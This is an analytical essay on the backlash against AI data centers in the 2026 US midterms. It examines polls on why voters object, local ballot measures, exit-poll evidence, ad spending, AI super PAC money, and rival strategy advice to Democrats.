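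Because opposition is broad, Republican politicians can take up the issue too, and in Ohio both candidates for governor did. NHPR's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that the Democrat, Amy Acton, proposed a "conditional moratorium" in July, and that the Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, followed in August with a moratorium until the legislature passed new rules. Ramaswamy said that only property taxes came up more often among Ohioans' concerns. The two proposals were fairly close, but Acton had presented hers with an argument like the memo's, that Ohio could not trust Ramaswamy to protect communities from "his fellow big-tech billionaires".

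### The ballot measures of 3 November

Unlike a poll response, a vote on a ballot measure can help stop a project. On 3 November, voters approved 40 of 41 data center measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers first published in The Conversation. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC, which also counted 41 measures, across ten states.

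Cities, counties and states run these votes, and no federal agency keeps a list, so the total depends on what people choose to count. The researchers' count of 41 includes a Kansas prohibition on a type of battery storage, which a stricter count would exclude because battery storage is not a data center. A broader count could add other land-use questions that would affect more than data centers.

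The measures also varied widely in strength. Some were outright bans and others were moratoriums, including one in Maine that lasts 180 days. Others only require officials to approve a project or change the zoning rules that apply to it. Neither the researchers nor the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says how many of each there were. The researchers refer to "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio", which sounds like a state law, but Cato's description of city and county measures is more plausible because Cato counts 21 successful measures in Ohio alone.

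Cato gives two reasons for not treating the results as a national verdict. Those 21 measures come from a single state, which accounts for more than half the total if 40 passed, and the rules vary. Cato supports data centers, thinks towns should be free to reject them, and objects to Senator Sanders using the local votes to argue for a national ban. Its caution is sound regardless of one's view of data centers. Another reason for it is that measures tend to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed something and residents have organized against it, so these places were likely to vote against data centers. Public comments at local meetings overrepresent opponents too. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, reports a study of hundreds of meetings in which 90% of comments were negative, but people who are content with a project have little reason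 to attend.

Voters who support a milder measure don't necessarily oppose data centers either. In July, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered voters for ARI, the advocacy group that wants towns to bargain. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 42% chose the middle option, that data centers have benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29% thought the costs outweighed the benefits and that communities should limit construction, and 14% wanted communities to support it. A voter in the largest group could vote for a zoning measure and later accept a data center that complied with it.

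The votes confirm the direction of the polls and show that opponents will vote on the issue as well as answer surveys about it. By August, according to NationofChange, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers, a much broader base than 41 ballot measures. Neither figure shows who voted which way or why. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), The Intercept's report on the election, carries a summary in which voters "fought back against tech oligarchs" by blocking "water-sucking, heat-spewing data centers". The summary combines two explanations of the backlash, anger at tech oligarchs and objections to the data centers' physical effects, and a yes vote is consistent with either.

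### Whether people object to AI or to bills, water and noise

Many polls can't settle what the opposition is about because they gave people a list of reasons to choose from. Quinnipiac offered opponents three, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list had no option for people who opposed a data center because of AI. Morning Consult's list for ARI was longer but barely helps rank the concerns, since between 73% and 77% of voters were concerned about each item (ARI 2026). "Deals cut without public input" tied with higher electricity bills at 77%, so complaints about consent can evidently be as common as complaints about money, at least when a pollster suggests them.

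In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, 67% pointed to rising energy bills and 59% complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations (Fortune, 2026). Only about half were concerned about the local environment.

The order of reasons changes when people answer in their own words. In April, Gallup asked opponents why they objected, and half mentioned resource use, with water and energy at 18% each. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or a better use for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI. Results were similar in an August survey by the researchers in Talking Points Memo, where 28% of respondents gave environmental reasons, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility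 costs.

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June. "Water" and "power" were by far the most common words in opponents' answers among both Republicans and Democrats, though Democrats mentioned the environment much more often. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 76% of Pennsylvania voters in a July poll opposed a data center in their community, and quotes the Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy, who attributed the opposition to noise, water, taxes and "not understanding exactly what it is".

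This is the best evidence against the memo's second premise, because respondents gave their reasons without prompting. But it probably understates the role of AI, since a question about a data center invites answers about the building, and water is easier to mention to a pollster than a general unease about technology. The Virginia researchers also asked how much each of five factors, including the development of AI, had influenced people's opinions. Close to 80% of opponents said that all five had. So opponents rarely give AI as their first reason, but most accept it as one of their reasons when asked about it.

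Thomas's own evidence was that people were most opposed to data centers built specifically for AI, but in the existing polls, mentioning AI seems to have made almost no difference among people who took a side. In March, Gallup and Quinnipiac asked about AI data centers and found 71% and 65% opposed. Annenberg's February and March survey asked about new data centers in general and found 49% opposed, but it offered a neutral answer. Among people who took a side, opposition was 72% in Gallup's survey, 73% in Quinnipiac's and 70% in Annenberg's. The comparison is rough because the Annenberg survey was about AI, so its respondents may have had AI in mind anyway. The ideal test would put the same question to two random halves of a sample and mention AI to only one of them. RMG's question about telehealth and streaming did find a majority of those with an opinion in favor, but it listed the benefits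 of data centers and none of the drawbacks.

Gallup found that 71% of respondents opposed a local data center, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Few people are likely to think a data center is more dangerous than a nuclear plant, but the difference may not be about AI either, because a nuclear plant supplies electricity and a data center consumes it.

Two university teams have made this comparison more systematically, and they disagree. The Virginia researchers hold that people treat data centers as a stand-in for the AI industry. At Harvard, Stephen Ansolabehere concluded that people judge them much like any other big industrial project. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) presents his evidence. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of facility and converted their answers to a scale from 0,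 strong opposition, to 1, strong support. Petrochemical plants scored 0.37, data centers 0.51, car factories 0.57 and warehouses 0.61. Ansolabehere then estimated how closely support followed people's beliefs about a project's effects on prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Beliefs about quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any others. The apparent effect of electricity prices fell by about half once he accounted for the other beliefs.

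The Harvard result gives Democrats a reason not to talk only about electricity bills, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Ansolabehere's model didn't measure people's views of AI. If people expected a data center to make their town worse partly because they disliked the industry behind it, the model would have counted that dislike as a concern about quality of life. The survey was also taken when the public was evenly divided on data centers, so it can't explain why so many people turned against them in 2026.

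Annenberg's two surveys cover part of that change, and their results are harder for Thomas to explain. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points to 61%, while views of AI hardly changed. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference too small to be meaningful. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. The increase in opposition therefore didn't come from a growing dislike of AI. People who used AI heavily were also about as likely to oppose a local data center as people who never used it, 60% against 64%, even though the heavy users were far less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country.

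Thomas could reply that distrust of AI was already high and that people only learned this year that they could act on that distrust at a county meeting. That would fit the timing, but the Annenberg figures can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that people heard more about water and electricity. Thomas could also point out that the focus group members were willing to use AI but still objected to who controls it. The Annenberg surveys measured use, which is different from trust in the companies that make AI.

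The most direct support for Thomas comes from another advocacy group. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. With no AI-specific rules, 57% would keep a local data center out and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it. AI safety rules do nothing about noise or water, so if those were the only objections, the rules should have changed few minds. But people may have heard "guardrails" as a general promise that someone would protect them. The institute also says 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data center with guardrails. Those figures don't fit the 47%, and appear to come from a separate question that made people choose between a data center with guardrails and one without.

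Other sponsors have changed people's minds with different promises. Climate Power found that voters supported data centers by 25 points if clean energy powered them. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 56% supported a pledge, which the question attributed to Trump, that would make technology companies build their own power plants. Each sponsor tested the remedy it favors and found it popular. Higher bills reduced support in the January poll by Politico and Public First. Nearly a third of supporters of a local data center changed their minds if it would add $5 a month to household bills, and only a third still supported it at $50.

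These results fit Thomas's description of the backlash as "both/and" better than either explanation alone. People have several objections at once, and removing one wins over only some opponents. A safety law or a quieter data center with its own clean power would each probably reduce opposition considerably. The evidence doesn't support treating local complaints as a cover for something deeper.

The claim about concentrated wealth and power is the weakest part of the second premise, at least as a belief shared by both parties. In the October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, 54% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, including 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, eliminating jobs and leaving people unable to make decisions without it. Inequality isn't the same as corporate power,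 though, and the three-state poll found most Republicans wary of AI money in politics. Still, Democrats who talk about "AI oligarchs" may not be addressing the concerns of Republicans worried about the water supply.

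## Whether AI and data centers won votes in the midterms

After the results came in, Thomas told Politico that "the story could not be clearer" about the part the revolt against data centers had played, as Miller and colleagues report. The memo advises Democrats to build lasting power on the issue, and that advice depends on something like this being true. A poll finding that most people dislike data centers doesn't show that the dislike wins elections.

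An opinion changes a vote only if the voter gives the issue enough weight against everything else that separates the candidates, which political scientists call its salience. The voter must also believe that the candidates would act differently on the issue, and be someone who would otherwise have voted for the other side or stayed home. For example, a lifelong Democrat who hates a nearby data center and votes for a Democrat as usual adds nothing to the party's total.

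### Party loyalty and the national swing

Many Republicans opposed data centers and voted Republican anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of a local data center backed Democrats, but most self-identified Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for their own party. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes NBC's exit poll, in which 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community, far more than the share who vote for Democrats even in a landslide.

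Much else also favored Democrats. International Business Times Australia's *10 Reasons Republicans Lost Midterms* cites CBS figures in which Trump's approval was 38% and 89% of voters called the cost of living a major or crucial factor. *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026), by a conservative writer at Hot Air, cites an exit poll in which 74% said the same about the Iran war, and 62% of those voters sided with Democrats. It also quotes NBC's report that gas cost $4.14 a gallon, a record for an Election Day.

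A national swing like this moves most races in the same direction, so a Democrat who campaigned against data centers and won may have won for the same reasons as a Democrat who never mentioned them. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that Democrats had the advantage on every issue except immigration in NBC's exit poll. General dissatisfaction with Republicans would therefore be enough to explain a Democratic advantage on AI.

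Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute went much further than Thomas. Yao thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump, and the figures on prices and the war make that much easier to believe than Yao's view.

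### What voters told the exit polls

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said AI and data centers were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56%. Most news accounts describe the poll as asking about AI and data centers together, so the results don't distinguish voters worried about chatbots from those worried about electricity bills.

MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called the subject crucial or major. These are shares of each party, not of all the voters who gave that answer, since they add up to more than 100%. If Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up about a third of the electorate, about 64% of independents would have given that answer, and Democrats would have been only about 39% of the voters who did.

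The figure for independents, though only an estimate, supports the memo's argument more strongly than the headline figure does. Independents have weaker party loyalties, and they favored Democrats by a double-digit margin in CNN's exit poll. But they may have done so because of prices or Iran, and a voter can call AI a major factor even if it didn't change their vote.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an October NBC poll, taken three weeks or less before the election, in which 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. This is consistent with the exit poll's 56% because the NBC poll made people choose one issue, while the exit poll let them rate each issue separately and call several crucial. A person who puts groceries first and data centers fourth counts toward the 56% but not the 3%. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin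 found strong opposition to data centers, but voters were more concerned about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

The 3% probably understates the issue's influence, since voters connect data centers to the cost of living. In the Reason article, Christian Britschgi points out that the main complaint about data centers is that they raise electricity prices, and that a plurality in the same October poll named the cost of living as their top issue. Britschgi thinks the public is wrong about data centers and Trump is right, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlash.

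But if data centers mattered mainly as part of the cost of living, they helped Democrats for a different reason from the one in the memo. Candidates can win over voters who want lower bills even if those voters don't care who controls AI. The Democratic pollster Zac McCrary told Egan in *Data Centers Are Suddenly Everywhere in Democratic Campaigns* that voters were already looking for a fight over utility bills when data centers "gave voters a target".

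### The August survey

The survey researchers in Talking Points Memo tried to directly measure the link between data centers and the vote. In August they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults whether they opposed data centers in their communities, why, and how they planned to vote. Respondents gave their reasons in their own words. 65% were opposed, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Environmental reasons were the most common, well ahead of distrust of AI and its industry.

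Among data center opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. In states with a Senate race, the split was 47% to 28%. Much of these gaps could exist even if data centers had no effect on anyone's vote, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers.

As a rough calculation, suppose the sample had equal numbers of Democrats, independents and Republicans. At the survey's rates of opposition, Democrats would make up 39% of opponents and Republicans 27%. If partisans all backed their own party and independents split evenly, Democrats would lead among opponents by 12 points, about half of the 23-point lead in House races. Independents leaned Democratic this year, which would account for some of the rest.

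To address this problem, the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics, in effect comparing people who are alike in those ways, such as two moderate independents of the same age and education, only one of whom opposes data centers. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic. The article doesn't give the size of the remaining difference, which could be anywhere from trivial to decisive.

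Even a large remaining difference wouldn't show that opposition to data centers caused people to vote Democratic. Two independents with the same ideology can still differ in how angry they are about their electricity bill or how much they dislike Trump, and either could lead someone both to oppose data centers and to vote Democratic. Political preferences can also shape views on data centers, since people often take their opinions on newer issues from politicians they already support, and Trump had loudly praised data centers. An independent who had turned against Trump in the spring might have then turned against data centers because Trump liked them.

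Another limit is that the researchers asked adults in August how they intended to vote, and some will have changed their minds or not voted. Interviewing the same people several times during the year could have shown whether those who turned against data centers did so before or after moving toward Democrats. The researchers conclude only that the Democrats' efforts "may have resonated" with voters.

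### Whether the advertising worked

From January to August, Republicans and Democrats spent about the same amount on ads mentioning data centers in the races for governor, House and Senate. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) put the totals at just over $22 million for Republicans and just over $21 million for Democrats, based on figures from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. Both parties made largely the same argument, that data centers get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need reining in.

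By the end of the campaign, Democrats had pulled far ahead in spending on ads that mentioned AI data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a tally that Climate Power also drew from AdImpact. It put total spending at $311 million across 137 races, with $234 million from Democrats and $71 million from Republicans. If the two counts cover similar races, Democrats outspent Republicans by more than four to one on these ads after August.

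Climate Power cites a post-election survey by the polling firm Hart Research in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points. Neither party had an advantage on the issue in August. Asked whether Trump and his party cared more about data centers than about ordinary Americans, 56% of these voters agreed and 20% disagreed.

This is some of the best evidence that Democrats can separate themselves from Republicans on the issue, which the memo's argument requires. But it comes from an advocacy group that wants Democrats to act on data centers. Some of the 21 points also probably reflects a general move toward the party, since Democrats ended the campaign ahead on nearly everything. Comparing the shift with Democrats' gains on health care or taxes over the same months would show how much the data center ads added.

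Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis of ad data by a commentator on X, cited by Reason. Just before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Britschgi suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats had less of a contrast to offer.

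A simpler explanation is that campaigns advertise most where they might lose. A Democrat in a safe seat needs few ads on any subject and usually wins by more than a Democrat in a swing district. The analysis would need to compare similar districts to be evidence against the ads. Every list of winning candidates who campaigned on the issue has the same problem.

### Ohio: Brown against Husted

Data centers played a bigger part in Ohio's Senate race than in any other, and Republicans themselves said the issue was hurting them there. In August, the National Republican Senatorial Committee sent leading AI companies a private one-page memo headed "Ohio Data Center Risk", which Axios obtained and reported in *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies*. The committee wrote that Sherrod Brown, the Democratic challenger, had made data centers his "de facto opponent" and that the strategy was working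 against Senator Jon Husted. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes the committee's claim that data centers were hurting Husted "more than any other thing in this race".

Brown had spent millions of dollars over the summer on ads tying Husted to data centers and higher utility bills. Pete Maysmith, president of the League of Conservation Voters, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Husted had voted for large tax breaks for data center developers and that those votes had been a major factor in the race. A Fox News poll the week before the Republican memo showed Brown ahead by eight points.

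The Republican committee wrote its memo to AI companies, which it wanted to pay for a campaign to improve the image of data centers. It warned them that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere would avoid the next project. The memo is unusual evidence because the committee had nothing to gain from telling the public that Democrats had found a winning issue, but it did have a reason to tell the companies that their reputation was the problem, rather than the president's approval rating or the price of gas.

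Help did follow, whether or not the memo prompted it. On 31 August, Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, planned to spend millions of dollars defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The nonprofit had about $50 million in cash. Brown still won, and Democrats also took the Senate seat in Kansas.

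The outcome in Ohio looks less remarkable beside the results elsewhere, because Democrats also won four states that Trump had carried by larger margins in 2024. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) lists Texas, Kansas, Iowa, Ohio and North Carolina among the states where Democrats gained Senate seats, and they also won South Carolina. Trump had carried Ohio by 11 points, Iowa by 13, Texas by 14, Kansas by 16 and South Carolina by 18.

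Brown's eight-point lead in the August poll would be a 19-point shift from Trump's margin in Ohio. In South Carolina, where Darline Graham received 46.5% of the vote, the equivalent shift was between 18 and 25 points, depending on how many votes went to minor candidates. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran on a technology platform, but it included online protections for children and phone-free schools. Brown also started from a stronger position than most challengers, since he had represented Ohio in the Senate for 18 years and lost his seat in 2024 by less than four points.

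Ohio's race for governor is another reason to doubt that the contrast over data centers explains Brown's win. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) lists Ohio among three states where Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorship. But Amy Acton's Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, had proposed a moratorium of his own, so she won with a much smaller policy difference than Brown had. Husted probably lost some votes over data centers, but Brown could well have won anyway.

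### Texas, Georgia and Michigan

In Texas, Republican Greg Abbott changed sides on data centers but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium. Abbott had said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Hinojosa said the pause was "in name only".

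Voters may have punished Abbott for a reversal they didn't believe. That would support the memo's case, because it would mean a Republican can't neutralize the issue just by copying the Democrat's position. But according to Miller and colleagues, Democrats won nearly all the statewide races in Texas, which suggests that something hurt the whole Republican ticket.

Exit polls suggest some of those other causes. In the Texas Senate race, about six in ten Hispanic voters supported James Talarico, after splitting much more evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024. CBS News found that majorities of Latino voters nationally called the cost of living crucial to their vote. Most Texas voters also doubted that Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, had the right character for the Senate. Paxton had also reversed his position on data centers.

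NPR found that more than half of Republican spending on data center ads through August went to Georgia, yet Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat who ran partly on a moratorium, won the governorship. In Florida, a group supporting the Republican Byron Donalds paid more than $2.5 million for an ad promising to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates", and Donalds won. Republicans can evidently campaign against data centers and win where other political conditions allow it.

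Michigan had prominent data center campaigns at two levels. Abdul El-Sayed, then an insurgent in the Democratic Senate primary, held a rally in front of the OpenAI and Oracle site in Saline Township two months after construction began there, according to an NPR report carried by Oregon Public Broadcasting. He won the seat in November. An issue like this may matter more in a primary, where voters can switch candidates without crossing party lines.

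PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* featured William Lawrence, who was running in Michigan's 7th district, among the candidates making use of anger over data centers. A House race, unlike a governor's race, can be compared with races in neighboring districts that share the same national mood, gas prices and candidates at the top of the ticket. One district's result would show very little, but if Democrats who focus on data centers gain more ground than Democrats next door who don't, and the pattern holds across many pairs of districts, the issue is a likely reason.

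### Whether AI money hurts candidates

In the three-state poll, about three-quarters of likely voters said AI super PAC money would make them less likely to support a candidate. The campaign offered several tests of whether voters act that way, most of them in primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

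According to The Intercept, the networks pulled back because they saw how the public felt about data centers and AI. Leading the Future gave a different reason, which could also be true: money has more effect in primaries, where it can make an unknown candidate familiar and shape that candidate's approach to AI policy (UA.News, citing TechCrunch).

The table shows money from Leading the Future and the pro-regulation Public First, based on figures from NDTV Profit and Miller and colleagues. The figure for Graham includes money from Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future.

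| Candidate | AI-linked spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York House primary | $8 million against him from Leading the Future, $15 million for him from Public First | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina House primary | More than $1.6 million for her from Public First | Won narrowly |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida House | More than $300,000 for him in the primaries from Leading the Future | Won in November |
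| Byron Donalds, Republican, Florida governor | More than $2 million for him from Leading the Future | Won |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for her from the Leading the Future network and Building the Future | Lost |

Bores's defeat is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim that AI money is toxic. He had written New York's AI safety law, and the industry's effort to beat him became national news. Voters in a Manhattan Democratic primary should have been about as receptive as any to a warning about AI billionaires, but he still lost. The race also doesn't show that industry money can buy a result, because nearly twice as much outside AI money supported Bores as opposed him.

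Voters can punish a candidate for taking AI money only if they know about it, and the ads rarely mention it. The Los Angeles Times describes primary ads from both networks that praised candidates for standing up to drug companies or for having Trump's support. The groups that paid for them had names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC. In one Montana primary, a Republican lost by 30 points to an opponent who had received $877,000 in ads from a super PAC backed by OpenAI's co-founder. Respondents to the three-state poll learned where the money came from before giving their opinions, so the result is better evidence of what might happen if an opponent publicizes the donation than of what happens when AI groups spend.

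The networks' overall records don't show whether AI and data centers won votes either. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 (85%) won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the total. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. Leading the Future's higher rate doesn't mean that voters prefer the industry's candidates, because it mostly backed people in safe seats, who would have won without its help and might have won even if its spending had lost them a few points.

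Its riskier choices did badly. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cited Wired. Graham lost, and so did two House candidates whom its Republican arm supported, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. All three were Republicans in a terrible year for the party. The money for Graham arrived in the final weeks because the seat already looked vulnerable, and nearly two-thirds of South Carolina voters said she lacked the right experience.

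The best evidence for the Guardrails Alliance's argument is the defeat of Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles. He lost to a democratic socialist, so anger at Trump and loyalty to the Democratic Party can't easily explain the result. The Guardrails Alliance also spent money there to publicize his industry backing, which most AI-funded ads don't mention. But Gomez was already a weak incumbent in a district with many voters to his left. In 2022, before Leading the Future existed, he beat another left-wing challenger by less than three points. One race isn't enough to separate the effect of the money from the effect of his existing weakness.

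The largest sums came from individuals. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, including roughly $224 million for Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $116 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans. This spending was not enough to stop the national swing, but it is poor evidence about AI money in particular, since Musk was a well-known and divisive political figure long before the fight over data centers.

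Some donors came to see their association with Leading the Future as a liability. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. Protests by OpenAI employees after the Bores race led Brockman to withdraw his second donation. Pressure from colleagues and allies can cut off a super PAC's money even if voters don't notice who paid for its ads.

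## Competing advice to Democrats on AI

Democratic leaders gave their candidates little idea of what to say about AI before the midterms. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) criticized the party for offering "almost no directional guidance", with only one-off proposals, mostly from the left, that the wider caucus had not adopted. Democrats were already divided in December 2025, when Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) described one camp that wanted to embrace AI to beat China and win data center jobs, and another that wanted to slow it down. Consultants, climate groups, campaigners and AI companies all offered the party advice, most of them before the Guardrails Alliance sent its memo.

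### Consultants who advised silence

In mid-September 2026, Politico reported that Democratic consultants were privately telling candidates in battleground races not to talk about regulating AI. According to passages quoted by Common Dreams, the consultants feared "a tidal wave of spending" by technology groups. They worried most about Leading the Future, which had spent more than $25 million in that year's primaries. The campaigns didn't know what would provoke the group, because Elon Musk and two leading AI chief executives had called for more regulation the week before.

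By June, AI super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to OpenSecrets figures in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In his Semafor column *View*, Weigel (2025) compared Leading the Future's plan to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Republicans thanked for beating Democrats in 2024.

A consultant's job is to win one race. A single candidate's position on AI will hardly change federal policy, but it could attract millions of dollars in attack ads. Silence can therefore make sense for that candidate, even if the party loses an issue when every candidate stays quiet. A super PAC can also intimidate candidates into silence without spending money against them.

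Warren Gunnels, a senior aide to Bernie Sanders, answered the consultants with an obscene dismissal followed by "End Citizens United, Ban super PACs." He cited polls suggesting that a strong position on AI and data centers would help candidates. But his proposed remedy is better advice about what the party should stand for than about how a candidate can survive an attack. It could not have protected anyone in November, because undoing *Citizens United* would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal.

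Gunnels turned out to be mostly right. The AI networks put only about 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, so most of the spending the consultants feared never came, though there might have been more if more candidates had ignored the consultants. Alex Bores's experience was more mixed. Weigel reported that becoming Leading the Future's first target boosted his campaign, but he lost the primary seven months later. Thomas would probably advise candidates in his position to focus attention on the source of the money, as her group tried to do in the Gomez race.

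### Democrats who fear looking one-sided

Some Democrats were more worried about how attacks on data centers would look. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), an anonymous House Democratic staffer accepted that following Sanders might have "a political upside" but saw an equal risk of "seeming as myopic and one-sided as Republicans are". Consultants and advocates also told Axios that some Democrats feared losing even more support in Silicon Valley, a concern about money and allies that could exist even if attacking data centers lost the party no votes.

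Riki Parikh of the lobbying group Alliance for Secure AI Action recommended Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, for whom Parikh once worked, as a model for Democrats. Warner's first reelection ad combined concern about jobs and prices with a promise that innovation could give everyone "a fair shot at the American dream". In July, alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations started the American Innovation Policy Forum to develop a center-left position on AI, beginning with listening sessions around the country, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Obama called for AI oversight in September.

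The moderate approach also had some support in the House. Hakeem Jeffries created a Democratic commission on AI, and one of its leaders, Ted Lieu of California, said its aim was a federal standard. To win over technology companies, Lieu asked whether they wanted rules from 17 states or from Congress. Companies would find federal rules most attractive if those rules replaced the state ones, which Thomas's focus groups opposed. Eleven advocacy groups complained to Jeffries that the commission's leaders had deep ties to Big Tech.

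The staffer made the comment in January, when the public was still fairly evenly divided on local data centers. By the summer, large majorities opposed them, so condemning a local project no longer seemed to carry as much risk as benefit. The worry is still partly valid for a national halt, or for a message that sounds hostile to the technology itself. Thomas could agree with much of this, since the Guardrails Alliance says it isn't against technology. But she wants Democrats to confront the companies' power, and Warner's ad shows how a candidate can talk about AI and jobs without doing that.

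### Climate Power's advice

Climate Power sent a memo in August, three months before the Guardrails Alliance. Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* reports that the memo went to the Democratic National Committee, the party's House, Senate and gubernatorial campaign committees, and almost every potential 2028 presidential candidate. The Guardrails Alliance wrote to people who were about to govern rather than planning campaigns.

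Climate Power's main message was that Trump and Republicans had written the industry "a blank check" to push up electricity bills, pollute the air and use up water. It recommended that Democrats unite around making technology companies pay their own way, run data centers on clean energy, and give communities a "real say" and information about water and energy use. It left open whether to seek "real, enforced guardrails" or a temporary moratorium, so Democrats who disagreed about construction could use the same message.

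Pollution was the newer part of this pitch. In late July, Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026) reported that Climate Power was advising candidates to raise it because the backlash had so far been mostly about electricity bills. The advice suits the group's own cause, but it also fits the polls in which data center opponents gave reasons in their own words, naming water, energy and pollution far more often than AI.

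Axios pointed out that Republicans and the White House also said technology companies should cover their own costs. Climate Power answered that "Trump owns the party's position", whatever individual Republicans promised. Jesse Lee, a senior adviser to the group, predicted that a Republican Congress would be an "army for data centers". The post-election survey that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue suggests that linking Republicans to Trump worked, though Climate Power itself publicized the survey. That link may not last, because Trump can't run in 2028 and the next Republican nominee can take a different position.

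From Thomas's point of view, the greater weakness of Climate Power's advice is that a company could follow most of it without giving up any influence over AI. It could pay for its electricity, buy clean energy, publish its water use and consult the neighbors, then build as many data centers as it wanted. A climate group has no particular reason to object to that, but a group worried about who controls AI does.

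### The moratorium as a strategy

Some campaigners want Democrats to promise a national moratorium on new data centers, a demand that companies can't easily meet on their own terms. On 11 June, more than 500 organizations asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of new data centers until it had passed adequate regulations. Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* reports that the environmental group Food & Water Watch organized the letter. Its organizing director, Emily Wurth, wanted people to consider "not how, but if" the industry could operate responsibly.

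The October opinion piece in Common Dreams turned this into election advice. It urged Democrats to support a ban on "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) and a moratorium, and to make both a top priority in the new year. Its main evidence was a late September Quinnipiac poll in which 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their communities.

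The piece also cited the Ratepayer Protection Act as a warning against half measures. House Democrats voted overwhelmingly for the bill, although by the piece's account it contained only nonbinding suggestions for state and local governments. Chuck Schumer then called it a "fraud" and rallied Democrats to kill it. A moratorium is harder to water down unnoticed, because people can see whether construction has stopped.

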